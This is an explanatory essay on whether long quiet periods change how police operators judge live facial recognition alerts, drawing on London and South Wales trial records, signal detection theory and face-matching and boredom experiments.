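# Automation bias after long quiet periods: how surveillance operators decide whether to act on a computer-generated match

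## How a camera alert becomes a police stop

Live facial recognition software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist, a set of stored face images of people the police want to find. When the software finds a possible match, it alerts a human operator. If the operator judges the match credible, officers try to stop the person. Alerts can be rare, so an operator may wait hours for one and then have a few seconds to judge it, and the question is whether the wait changes the decision.

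Fussey and Murray, two researchers at the University of Essex, watched London's Metropolitan Police test the technology. One ten-hour deployment produced a single alert, which led to a stop and turned out to be wrong. In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019), they suggested measuring how readily operators judge a match credible and intervene after long periods of inactivity, and how accurate their decisions are. An operator's readiness to intervene could change without any change in accuracy, or the reverse.

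Operators still experience lulls, or long stretches of a shift without an alert. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a deployment in Harlesden on 8 January that produced two alerts in four hours and 51 minutes, from an estimated 5,940 faces. Two days earlier, operators in Ilford received twelve alerts in six hours. Alerts have been even rarer at railway stations. In *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), the campaign group Big Brother Watch cited a report in the newspaper *Metro* that British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false.

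### From the watchlist to the street

The police assemble the watchlist first. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), which defines terms for forces in England and Wales, describes it as a set of known reference images, normally selected from a much larger collection, that the force creates for a particular deployment. The London lists of January 2026 had about 16,800 entries. Old or poor pictures make matching harder for both the software, which compares passers-by with them, and the operator, who later has to do the same. The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), written for immigration enforcement at ports, therefore tells staff to consider whether a face may have aged since the picture was taken.

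Only part of the camera's view, the zone of recognition, gives images sharp enough for comparison, so the software never checks some of the people who walk through the picture. It turns the key features of each usable face into a mathematical template and compares that with the templates on the watchlist.

The software gives each comparison a similarity score, which measures how alike it finds the two faces. The scale depends on the algorithm, and in the London trials it ran from zero to one. Because the score measures resemblance, 0.7 does not mean a 70 per cent chance that the images show the same person. The software raises an alert when a score reaches a set threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more of the people on the list but also produces more wrong matches, in which an alert pairs a passer-by with a different person. The trials used a threshold of 0.55. The Home Office now requires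 one above 0.64, and says that tests by the National Physical Laboratory detected no bias at that level. If no score reaches the threshold, the software blurs the passer-by's face and deletes the biometric data at once, according to the UK government's *Police Use of Facial Recognition Guide* (2025).

After an alert, a person judges whether the match is credible, a step called adjudication. In the London trials the operator decided "on the balance of probability", the civil courts' standard, which means only that something is more likely than not. Under the College of Policing's definition of adjudication, the person judging should also allow for factors relating to the matched individual (such as a head covering or a downward glance), the system, and the surroundings (such as glare or rain).

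Who makes the judgement varies. In the College's scheme, an engagement officer, who may approach the person, makes it with help from the system's operator. Under British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), either of them may review the alert. At ports, a police officer reviews the alert first and refers a match to an immigration officer, who must agree before a third person approaches the passenger. Below, "operator" means whoever makes the judgement, whatever their job title.

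The matched person keeps walking while all this happens. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* defines recognition time as the average delay between a watchlisted person passing the camera and the alert. It adds that acting on an alert always takes longer, since the operator must assess it and pass it on. Fussey and Murray found that where officers in London stood close to the cameras, a matched person would reach them within a few seconds of the alert. When officers stood further away, the operator had longer to think, but the risk of losing the person in the crowd was greater.

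If the operator accepts the match, nearby officers receive a spoken description or images on a handset. The officers' attempt to stop or approach the person is called an intervention. They then check the person's identity. In the trials, they usually asked for a document and otherwise used a mobile fingerprint scanner. British Transport Police rule out any action based on an alert alone, and the Home Office's procedure forbids intervening automatically after one. These rules guarantee that a person takes part in the decision, but not that the person judges the match independently of the computer's result.

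A correct match does not always lead to an arrest. Police confirmed all twelve of the Ilford alerts as correct; seven led to arrests, two to some other outcome and three to no action. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes a deployment in Victoria where an officer in the control van received an alert within an hour. Officers on the street questioned a man briefly and let him go. The police later said that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions and that there was no warrant for his arrest.

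### What the operator sees, and what a mistake costs

Operators have little evidence for judging a match, just the face from the camera, the face from the watchlist and a similarity score. When a correspondent let the police add her photograph to a watchlist for BBC's *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says*, the officers' handsets bleeped and showed both images, with a match of 0.7. The British Transport Police system also gives some context on why the listed person is of interest. This helps an operator judge how serious it would be to let the wanted person go, but not whether the passer-by is that person, and a hurried operator might find it hard to separate the two questions.

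The software also makes the operator's task harder, because it filters out the faces that least resemble anyone on the list. The wrong matches that remain tend to be lookalikes, at least by the algorithm's measure.

An operator can accept a wrong match. On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, a community worker, walked past cameras near London Bridge, and the system matched him to an image of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned him, asked him to prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. He says the episode left him distressed, angry and afraid it would happen again. These facts come from the summary of the High Court of Justice's judgment in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), which dismissed his claim. The court ruled on whether the force's later policy limited officers'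 discretion clearly enough and did not examine how the operator came to accept the match.

The opposite mistake is to reject a correct match. The Metropolitan Police's *Arrest landmark for Met officers using live facial recognition* describes a stop in Stratford, east London, in April 2025. Officers stopped a man whom police had linked to a machete robbery that January, in which the victim suffered life-changing injuries. He produced a false passport, but police identified him from earlier custody images. If the operator had dismissed the alert, officers would probably not have stopped him.

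Deployment records can reveal operators who accept matches too readily far more easily than operators who reject them too readily. If officers stop the wrong person, he can show who he is, and the force records what the College of Policing calls a confirmed false alert. When an operator rejects a match, nobody approaches the person, and the force counts the alert as false on the operator's judgement alone. If the match was correct, the rejection still looks correct in the statistics. Nor does it count as a "missed alert", a term the College keeps for cases in which a watchlisted person passes through the zone and the software raises no alert.

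### Vigilance decrement, boredom and automation bias

A *vigilance decrement* is a decline in detection or response speed as a monitoring task goes on. Judi See's *Vigilance* (2014), a research review for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, traces the laboratory study of it to wartime radar operators who missed more submarines the longer they were on watch. The decline is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. People in those tasks had to spot a faint signal themselves, whereas a facial recognition system alerts the operator to a possible match, so applying the finding to adjudication would require further evidence.

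*Boredom* is the unpleasant feeling of wanting something to engage with and not finding it. It may accompany a fall in performance, but operators can judge a match well or badly whether or not they are bored, so we can't infer anything about their decisions just from seeing that they are bored.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give a computer's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. An operator shows this bias by accepting a match between two visibly different faces because the software proposed it. Accepting a wrong match does not by itself prove automation bias, since a careful person without a computer might also mistake one brother for another.

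### Sensitivity and criterion

An operator who accepts more wrong matches after a lull may have become worse at comparing faces, or may be requiring less evidence before saying "match". Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Gawron (2019) explains in *The Watching*, another review of vigilance research, that the theory assumes the evidence reaching an observer varies, both when a signal is present and when there is only noise, and that the two sets of values form overlapping normal curves. Here, the evidence is how alike two faces look. Photographs of the same person look more alike on average than photographs of different people, but some strangers resemble each other and some photographs of the same person look different. The operator has to set a threshold somewhere in the overlap and accept any pair that falls above it.

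Suppose an experimenter shows an operator many alerts and knows which are correct. Let H be the share of true matches that the operator accepts and F the share of wrong ones. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 0.99 and z(0.16) is about −0.99. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves and measures how well the operator can tell true matches from wrong ones. When d′ is zero, the operator is guessing. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the operator requires to accept a match. It is zero when the line lies midway between the curves, and a lower value means the operator accepts matches more readily.

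In an invented example, an operator in a busy hour accepts 84 per cent of true matches and 16 per cent of wrong ones, which gives d′ ≈ 2.0 and c = 0. After a lull, the same operator accepts 93 per cent of true matches and 31 per cent of wrong ones. Now d′ = 1.48 + 0.50 ≈ 2.0, almost the same as before, but c = −½(1.48 − 0.50) ≈ −0.49. The operator is no worse at telling faces apart but accepts about twice as many wrong matches. For every 100 true and 100 wrong alerts, the police would stop nine more wanted people and fifteen more who were wrongly matched.

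Another operator might accept 69 per cent of true matches and 31 per cent of wrong ones after the lull. The share of wrong matches accepted is the same as in the first case, but c is back at zero and d′ has halved to about 1.0. This operator has not become readier to say "match" but has lost some ability to tell true matches from wrong ones. Distinguishing the two cases requires both H and F, and H cannot be calculated from the street record because nobody checks the rejected alerts.

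A low criterion is not a fault in itself. Gawron expresses the criterion as a likelihood ratio, β: how many times likelier the evidence must be under a true match than under a wrong one before the observer says yes. (With normal curves of equal width, β = e^(c·d′), so c = 0 corresponds to β = 1.) The best value depends on how common signals are and on what each outcome is worth:

optimum β = [P(noise) ÷ P(signal)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

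If wrong alerts are three times as common as correct ones and the stakes are equal, the operator should act only on evidence that is at least three times as likely to appear when an alert is correct as when it is wrong. If missing the person is also three times as bad as stopping a stranger, including in each case the lost benefit of the right decision, the two considerations cancel and β returns to one. A change in the operator's threshold after a lull is an error only if it moves the threshold away from the level that the alerts and the stakes justify. Gawron notes that the psychologist Donald Broadbent questioned assumptions behind this arithmetic, including that the curves are normal and equally wide and that people can arrange everything they perceive on a single scale.

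There are three main views of how a quiet period affects an operator's decision. The first is that it makes operators too ready to accept a match, because an alert offers relief from waiting and a reason to act. The second is that operators become slower and less attentive, or stop expecting anything important, and so miss or dismiss alerts that deserve action. The third is that the length of the quiet period matters less than who sees the alert, how many people judge it, how long they have and what their instructions encourage.

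## What researchers saw in London's control rooms

The question about long quiet periods came from watching officers at work. The Metropolitan Police held ten test deployments of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019, and Fussey and Murray observed the last six. Fussey, a sociologist, led the observation, and Murray, a lawyer, led the legal analysis. During these tests, officers were looking for real suspects and stopping real people.

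Fussey observed each deployment from beginning to end. He spent most of his time in the control room, a fixed room at Stratford and a police van elsewhere. The officers there watched the camera feeds, discussed each alert and sent colleagues after the matched person. He also attended briefings and debriefings and talked to officers on the street. Fussey, Davies and Innes report more than 50 hours of London observations in *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*. The researchers logged the outcome of each alert on the spot and checked their figures with the force afterwards.

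Observation of this kind helps researchers learn how officers reach a decision and notice things nobody had thought to measure. It is a poor way to establish causes, because nobody controlled when the alerts came, and the watchlist, the site, the number of supporting officers and the reliability of the radios all varied between deployments.

### Forty-two alerts

The system raised 46 alerts over the six deployments. Fussey and Murray left out three that came before the street officers were in position, and a fourth that repeated an earlier match of the same person. They counted an alert as accepted whenever officers tried to intercept the person, even if those discussing it in the van later rejected the match. The table gives the 42 remaining alerts by deployment.

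| Deployment | Watchlist entries | Alerts | Accepted | Identity checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 489 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, 26 July 2018 | 306 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 2,401 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 1,996 | 15 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
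| Total | | 42 | 26 | 22 | 8 |

Officers accepted 26 of the 42 alerts, or 62 per cent. They failed to reach four of the people flagged, usually because they lost them in the crowd, and checked the identity of the other 22. Fourteen of those 22 were wrong matches.

Fussey and Murray conclude that human judgement of the matches was "extremely unreliable". They may be right, but the figures also allow a kinder reading, because nobody checked the 16 people whose alerts the operators rejected. If those 16 alerts and the four unresolved ones were all wrong, the software produced 34 wrong matches and eight correct ones. The operators' review would then have been useful, since it removed 16 wrong matches and no correct ones, though it let 18 wrong ones through. If instead half of the rejected alerts were correct, the operators accepted only 50 per cent of the true matches and 69 per cent of the wrong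 ones, and would have done better by guessing. Fussey and Murray acknowledge the problem by reporting only "verified" correct and incorrect matches.

The officers also overruled the software more often as the trials went on. They accepted the first seven alerts, six of which were wrong. They first overruled the software almost midway through the third deployment, at 13:28 on 17 December 2018 in Soho, when it matched a passer-by to a much older woman on the watchlist and they let the person walk on. From then on they rejected 16 of the remaining 35 alerts.

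Fussey and Murray saw officers become more confident in their own judgement as the trials went on. Early briefings may have held that confidence back. Officers heard at every briefing that an alert alone did not establish identity, but at one in June 2018 they also heard that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". The researchers found this overconfidence in the system mostly at the earlier deployments, and more among those who gave the briefings than among equipment operators.

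### One alert in ten hours

The deployment that prompted the question about inactivity took place at the Westfield shopping centre in Stratford, east London, on 26 July 2018. Its watchlist was the shortest of the six. Two days earlier, an officer had told a briefing that "the technology is very accurate, despite misinformation".

For most of the day the system raised no alert at all. Late in the afternoon it matched a woman to a watchlist entry for serious firearms offences. The operators judged the match credible and asked the officers outside to stop her. Those officers were standing so close to the cameras that she had already passed them and disappeared into the shopping centre. The centre's own security cameras picked her up again, officers checked her identity, and she was not the woman on the list. (Fussey and colleagues supply the time of day and the firearms offences, in an account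 that gives no date but fits this deployment.)

Officers accepted this alert after waiting all day, but the long wait isn't needed to explain why. At that stage of the trials, they were accepting every usable alert. Four weeks earlier, the same force had deployed at the same shopping centre for a much shorter time and received four usable alerts. Officers accepted all four, some of them immediately, and all four were wrong.

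The firearms entry also matters, because letting an armed suspect walk into a crowded shopping centre would be a serious error. The best criterion for acting on such an alert is therefore lower, however long the operator has waited for it. Fussey and colleagues observed that some officers considered the type of offence when judging a match, but don't say whether it determined this decision.

Fussey and Murray draw cautious conclusions from the episode, which they discuss in a short passage on operational settings, the less tangible features of the room in which people work. Alerts came in clusters, so officers sometimes had to deal with two at once and at other times had nothing to do for hours. Earlier researchers had found that operators in closed-circuit television control rooms got bored, and Fussey and Murray noticed how abruptly the mood changed at Stratford when the alert came. They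 say they don't doubt the officers' ability to act professionally when called on.

Fussey and Murray end the passage by proposing to measure decisions after long inactivity. They list judging a match credible and deciding to intervene as separate items, which makes sense because in London officers sometimes set off after a person while their colleagues were still discussing the images. Their evidence was one striking afternoon, which gave them good reason to propose the measurement. They report no results from one, and they do not claim that inactivity had any effect.

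### Decisions after long and short gaps

Fussey and Murray did not compare operators' decisions after shorter and longer waits, but their records allow a rough first test. They list the time of every alert in the two Soho and two Romford deployments, which shows how long operators had waited for each one. The counts below are new calculations from their tables.

The calculation measures each gap from the previous alert on the same day. It leaves out the alerts that Fussey and Murray discount, as well as the first alert of each day, because the tables do not list when the operators began watching. If the previous alert was a discounted one, the gap is still measured from it, since the operators presumably saw it. The Stratford deployments, including the ten-hour day, are also left out because they have no recorded times. That leaves 35 of the 42 alerts, with gaps of between one minute and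 three hours ten minutes.

Officers accepted eight of the nine alerts that came after gaps of 45 minutes or more, and 12 of the 26 that came after shorter gaps. They were also right more often after the long gaps. Of the accepted alerts that led to an identity check, five of six were correct after long gaps and three of ten after shorter ones. The higher acceptance rate is what one would expect if waiting made operators readier to say "match", but if officers were accepting alerts just to break the monotony, one would also expect more wrong stops after long gaps.

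These are the nine alerts that followed a long gap:

| Date and time | Gap | Similarity score | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December, 13:20 | 1 h 56 min | 0.56 | Accepted | Correct |
| 17 December, 14:22 | 54 min | 0.57 | Accepted | Wrong |
| 18 December, 13:00 | 1 h 6 min | 0.63 | Accepted | Correct |
| 18 December, 15:44 | 1 h 54 min | 0.58 | Accepted | Lost in the crowd |
| 31 January, 11:20 | 1 h 11 min | 0.57 | Accepted | Lost in the crowd |
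| 31 January, 14:30 | 3 h 10 min | 0.69 | Accepted | Correct |
| 31 January, 15:47 | 50 min | 0.68 | Accepted | Correct |
| 14 February, 13:32 | 3 h 3 min | 0.58 | Rejected | Not checked |
| 14 February, 14:55 | 1 h 2 min | 0.83 | Accepted | Correct |

The difference in acceptance does not show that waiting changed anyone's judgement, even though it looks large. One problem is that the 45-minute cutoff was chosen after looking at the data and has no basis in theory. Lowering it to 30 minutes adds three alerts to the longer waits, all of which the operators rejected, and the difference shrinks to eight of 12 accepted after longer waits against 12 of 23 after shorter ones. Raising it to an hour gives six of seven against 14 of 28.

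Where the line is drawn changes how unusual the result looks. If the 20 acceptances had fallen at random among the 35 alerts, a group of nine would have received eight or more of them about three times in 100. With the 30-minute line, a group of 12 would have received eight or more about 32 times in 100. Even the first figure makes the result look stronger than it is, because it doesn't account for the choice of line and treats each alert as independent, although alerts on the same day shared a site, a watchlist and probably many of the same officers.

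The alerts also differed in their similarity scores. Four of the nine long-gap alerts scored 0.63 or more, while no short-gap alert scored above 0.61. Officers accepted all four, and all four were correct. The faces in those pairs may have looked more alike, in which case a fresh operator would have accepted them too. The score could also have influenced the decision directly, as Fussey and colleagues saw several cases in London in which a high score inclined officers to stop someone.

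Without those four alerts, operators accepted four of five alerts after long gaps and 12 of 26 after short ones. A difference that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The apparent advantage in accuracy also mostly disappears, with one correct match in two checks after long gaps and three in ten after short ones. There is no obvious reason why a lull would produce high-scoring alerts, and with so few cases the overlap may be a coincidence. Still, it makes the effect of waiting hard to separate from the effect of match quality.

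### Who decided, and what they had been doing

On the last day in Romford, street officers with handheld devices, rather than operators watching a screen in the van, made the decisive choice on five alerts. All five came after short gaps, and the officers accepted every one. Their decisions are weak evidence of how a lull affects operators. Excluding them sharpens the contrast, leaving eight of nine alerts accepted after long gaps and seven of 21 after short ones. The handheld devices therefore can't explain the difference, but the full comparison does mix street officers' decisions with those of operators in the van.

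Even in the van, some of the matches counted as "accepted" are ambiguous. On 18 December one officer left to stop a man while his colleague was still studying the images. The colleague decided that the age difference made the match unlikely, but the man turned out to be the person on the watchlist. On 31 January officers went looking for someone, couldn't find the person, and then concluded that the match had probably been wrong. Fussey and Murray count both as acceptances, which is reasonable because they were interested in attempts to stop people. A psychologist interested in how much evidence an operator demands might have counted both as rejections, which would lower the number of acceptances after long gaps from eight of nine to six of nine. Some of the acceptances after short gaps would need recoding too.

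The one wrong stop after a long gap also had a more immediate cause than boredom. The radio and tablets had failed, and the officer had almost no time to compare the faces before deciding to run after the man.

Officers were not necessarily idle during the long gaps between alerts. In the 71 minutes before the 11:20 alert on 31 January, an officer photographed somebody who seemed to be avoiding the cameras, checked the picture against the watchlist and made an arrest. Regulators and politicians visited the control room during most deployments. The three-hour gap on 14 February began with an alert that sounded while staff were still setting up, so the operators may not have been on watch for all of it. It was also the only long gap that ended with operators rejecting the match. If set-up alerts did not count as the start of a gap, this one would drop out of the comparison, and operators would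 have accepted all eight of the remaining matches that followed long gaps.

The short gaps also do not show how operators behave when they are alert and unhurried. Six of the 26 alerts that followed short gaps arrived within four minutes of the one before. Officers accepted only two of those six, compared with ten of the other 20. On 14 February an alert came a minute after another that the van was still dealing with, and the operators had nobody free to radio it through. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from overload after short gaps rather than eagerness after long ones.

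Lastly, the comparison cannot separate sensitivity from criterion. After short gaps, officers accepted three alerts that proved correct and seven that proved wrong, and rejected 14 that nobody checked. Excluding the two people they lost, officers accepted somewhere between 18 per cent of the true matches (three of 17), if every rejection was a mistake, and all of them, if every rejection was right. That range is too wide to make d′ or c worth calculating.

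### The same pattern in South Wales

South Wales Police ran trials in 2017 and 2018, and Fussey and colleagues compared the results with London's. They do not report how long each deployment lasted, so the number of alerts is only a rough guide to how quiet it was. At the five events that produced between three and ten alerts each, operators accepted 20 of 31 alerts, or 65 per cent. At the five that produced between 18 and 91 each, they accepted 60 of 237, or 25 per cent. At the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff, which produced 2,632 alerts over four days, they accepted 78, or 3 per cent.

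Operators were much more likely to accept alerts when they were rare, but probably because more of those alerts were correct. The Champions League watchlist contained many poor photographs, taken in bad light or with the head at an angle, and the software produced large numbers of wrong matches. The force later improved its images, adopted a better algorithm and raised the threshold. Changes like these should reduce the number of alerts and increase the share that are correct, so operators could accept a larger share of alerts without changing their standards.

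Operators at the football final were also bored, but their boredom and frustration came from many low-scoring wrong matches rather than a lack of alerts. A researcher who measured only how bored operators felt could easily confuse the two conditions.

### What a proper measurement would require

To carry out Fussey and Murray's proposal, a researcher would have to know who the matched people really were, including those whose matches the operators rejected. The London trials already provided some of this information. Alongside the operational watchlist, the force kept a "blue list" of police officers and staff whose faces it used to monitor the system. Fussey and Murray explain in *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom* that volunteers walked past the cameras to measure how often the software recognised them, and that this exercise was the basis of the widely reported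 claim that the technology was "70% effective".

The same method could test the operators. Volunteers could walk past the cameras at random times, some after a quiet period and some during a busy one, without the operators knowing which alerts were part of the test. Researchers would also have to insert wrong matches by pairing volunteers with lookalikes on the list. They could then compare how often operators accepted true and wrong matches in quiet and busy conditions, while keeping the similarity scores equal, which they could not do with ordinary alerts.

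To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing an acceptance rate of 80 per cent from one of 60 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs about 80 alerts in each group. The researcher must count true and wrong matches separately, which means about 160 alerts after long waits and 160 after short ones. More than 50 hours of observation in London yielded nine usable alerts after long gaps, so collecting 160 would take a long time. A simulated control room would be far more practical than a police van, though its operators would know that no dangerous person could get away.

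A search found no later study that made the measurement. Fussey and Murray's *Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2025), which draws on their access to police deployments, is the most likely place to find it. Fussey and colleagues had already gone a little further than the 2019 report by suggesting that tedium might make operators more willing to follow the algorithm, but they did not test this.

Official testing has concentrated on the software. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) describes how the two forces and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, studied the algorithms' performance in operational conditions. The laboratory has since assessed a newer system in its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Such tests can measure how often the software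 finds a face or raises a wrong match, but not how an operator responds to an alert at the end of a quiet afternoon.

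## The view that quiet hours make operators too ready to accept a match

After a long enough wait, an operator might be drawn to accept an alert even if the two faces aren't much alike, because accepting it gives them something to do. They can call the officers outside, follow the person on camera and hear how the stop went, whereas rejecting the alert means going back to watching an empty screen. This explanation would fit the ten-hour day at Stratford, when officers acted on their only alert and stopped the wrong woman.

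Two other lines of research also support this view. People who compare faces for a long time drift towards answering "same person", and people looking for something that has become rare sometimes start to see it where they would not have seen it before. Like boredom, these effects could lower an operator's criterion, c, without reducing sensitivity, d′. But boredom should grow with the length of the wait, the drift towards "same person" with the number of faces already compared, and the broadening of what people count as a target with the rarity of true matches. A quiet shift certainly involves a long wait, but it is less clear that it involves many face comparisons or a drop in the proportion of true matches.

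### Boredom as a reason to act

*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2014 experiment by Timothy Wilson, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues on what people do when left with nothing but their thoughts. Fifty-five students rated several stimuli, including a mild electric shock, and 76 per cent said they would pay to avoid feeling the shock again. Each then sat alone for 15 minutes, told to entertain themselves by thinking but free to give themselves the same shock. Twenty-five did so at least once, including 71 per cent of the men and 26 per cent of the women. Most of these stopped after one or two shocks, though one participant took 190.

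Wilson's team concluded that many people find it so hard to entertain themselves by thinking that they prefer an unpleasant distraction. If so, an operator several hours into an empty shift has a motive to welcome any alert and act on it.

In *Is thinking really aversive?* (2014), Fox, Thompson and colleagues pointed out that 57 per cent of participants never shocked themselves and only 17 per cent did so more than twice. (These percentages fit the 42 students who said they would pay to avoid the shock, rather than all 55.) A shock lasts a second or two, so nearly everyone spent nearly all of the 15 minutes just thinking. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues replied in *Would you fund this movie?* (2014) that they too had expected people to enjoy thinking, and were surprised that participants did not enjoy it much even with time to choose their topics.

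The experiment provides little evidence that boredom in particular made students press the button to shock themselves. Students who pressed it did not differ significantly from the others in how boring they found the wait.

Eder and colleagues ran four experiments with 254 people to find out why people give themselves electric shocks, adjusting the shock until each person found it slightly painful. The share of participants who shocked themselves ranged from 59 to 89 per cent across the experiments. In one experiment, participants could press buttons that gave a mild, medium or strong shock or a button that did nothing, and 88 per cent still shocked themselves. People who only wanted a break from their thoughts could have pressed the harmless button. The number of shocks rose with boredom ratings in the first experiment (a rank correlation of 0.31), but the researchers found no such relationship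 in the other three.

The timing also fits poorly with boredom as an explanation. In the two experiments that recorded it, participants first pressed a button after an average of 47 and 29 seconds. They pressed most often in the first few minutes and less as the wait went on. If boredom built up during the wait and drove the presses, they should have become more frequent. Eder and colleagues think many participants were curious about the shocks. Consistent with this, fewer people shocked themselves when they had tried every strength beforehand.

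Curiosity could still make an operator accept a doubtful match, because sending officers to stop the person is the surest way to find out who it is. But that curiosity would depend more on how new the system is than on how long the operator has waited. Although London officers accepted the first seven alerts of the trials, they had just heard how accurate the technology was, which could explain their decisions without curiosity.

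The shock experiments also differ from control-room work in that participants who pressed the button hurt only themselves and had no correct answer to get wrong. An operator who acts on a poor match sends colleagues to stop a stranger and usually learns of the mistake within minutes. The experiments make it plausible that idle people look for something to do, but they did not measure whether idleness makes people take greater risks with others or accept weaker evidence.

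### Making work on a quiet shift

Supervising drones and other unmanned vehicles is closer to surveillance work. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), participants monitored a simulation for four hours with very little to do. Hart's *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010), a master's thesis from the same laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment.

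Hart analysed results from 30 people, who sat in groups of three in a mock command centre. Each supervised four simulated vehicles that searched a map, tracked what they found and destroyed hostile targets. The software handled most of the tasks. It prompted participants to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and the whole session had only four targets to find. Participants had their phones, books, snacks, the internet and each other's company.

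The compulsory tasks took up 1.87 per cent of participants' time on average, but they spent 11.4 per cent working with the system. They revised plans unprompted, ordered extra searches and went back to edit the labels on targets. People who received prompts every half hour were about as busy as those who received them every ten minutes. (MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* gives the compulsory share as 5 per cent, the lowest level of activity the experiment aimed for, but Hart measured less.) Participants also tended to respond faster to prompts as the hours passed. One would expect this of people eager for something to do, but practice could also explain it.

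The extra work had mixed effects. Busier participants were better at finding targets, which required human input. But each additional percentage point of time spent working with the system was associated with a fall of about 0.64 percentage points in the time that the vehicles kept targets under observation. Hart attributes this to participants repeatedly interrupting software that did this job better when left alone. The result was only just statistically significant, but it is the closest the study comes to showing an idle operator doing harm by intervening too much.

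Even so, the study cannot show that quiet hours lead operators to accept a match on weaker evidence. Participants used a colour code to label targets as hostile or friendly, so unlike an operator comparing two faces, they had no ambiguous evidence to weigh. The score for destroying hostile targets was based on how many they destroyed and how quickly, not on whether they were readier to fire on doubtful ones.

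Bored operators also have other ways to pass the time, which gives them less reason to accept a poor match. Hart's participants were distracted for 44 per cent of the session, mostly by phones, reading, email or homework. Even so, Cummings and colleagues report that four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. The runner-up scored only 1 per cent below the winner by switching attention back to the system at intervals. Police operators can talk to colleagues or watch the street, which is how an officer in Romford made an arrest between two alerts.

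### Drift towards "same person"

Face-matching experiments come closer to the operator's decision. Participants see two photographs and say whether they show the same person. The researchers know the right answer, so they can calculate both d′ and c. Psychologists at the University of Kent have repeatedly found that, over a session, people get better at accepting pairs that match and worse at rejecting pairs that don't.

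In *Face matching in a long task*, Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues (2015) had students each judge 1,000 pairs of faces, half of them matching. Each pair showed a front view and a profile, cropped to the eyes, nose and mouth. The students took as long as they liked. They began at just over 80 per cent correct on both matching and mismatching pairs, but by the end they got only about half of the mismatching pairs right.

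The researchers tested two possible remedies from the UK Border Force. After every 200 pairs, 25 students took a five-minute break with magazines to read, and another 25 moved to a different testing booth. Neither remedy stopped the decline. Between the first break and the fourth, the first group's accuracy on mismatching pairs fell from 73 to 60 per cent, c from −0.23 to −0.46 and d′ from 1.89 to 1.58. These students had become worse at telling faces apart and readier to say "same person". Among the students who changed booths, c fell by about as much, from −0.20 to −0.44, but d′ did not change significantly between the first move and the last.

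Repetition can't be the whole explanation for the drift. The students saw the same 200 pairs five times, and two faces that keep appearing side by side might start to look like a match, but *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016) found the drift when students saw each pair only once. Forty students judged 200 pairs, again half of them matching, while a display showed whether they were keeping up with a time target. For half of the students the target tightened from ten seconds a pair to two, and for the rest it relaxed from two seconds to ten. The criterion fell over the session in both groups, so growing time pressure was not responsible. Haste was not responsible either, since the students whose target relaxed took longer over their decisions after the first block and still drifted.

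Their results also show that a lower criterion need not mean more wrong acceptances. Accuracy on matching pairs rose from 81 to 95 per cent as the time target relaxed, while accuracy on mismatching pairs stayed at 86 per cent. The students were readier to say "same person", but with more time they were also better at telling matching pairs from mismatching ones, and for mismatching pairs the two changes roughly cancelled out. In a second experiment, with fixed targets, the drift appeared at four and two seconds a pair but not at one second, perhaps because the students were already doing so badly.

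In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, Fysh and Bindemann (2017) used photographs that were harder to match. Students compared a good portrait with a student identity card picture taken at least three months earlier. This is a little closer to comparing a camera image with an old custody picture. Eighty students took part in the first experiment and 60 in the second. The table gives average results for each experiment's first and last blocks. The d′ and c values are approximate because they come from the group averages rather than from each student's answers.

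| Experiment and block | Matching pairs called "same" (H) | Mismatching pairs called "same" (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, first block | 66% | 26% | 1.06 | +0.12 |
| First experiment, last block | 81% | 47% | 0.95 | −0.40 |
| Second experiment, first block | 67% | 37% | 0.77 | −0.05 |
| Second experiment, last block | 76% | 46% | 0.81 | −0.30 |

Fysh and Bindemann's own analysis of each student's answers is consistent with this view. The criterion fell significantly in both experiments, but sensitivity did not. The evidence from the second experiment is weaker because the loss of accuracy on mismatching pairs was not statistically significant by itself. An operator whose judgement shifted as much as the students' did in the first experiment would accept 15 more of every 100 true matches and 21 more of every 100 wrong ones.

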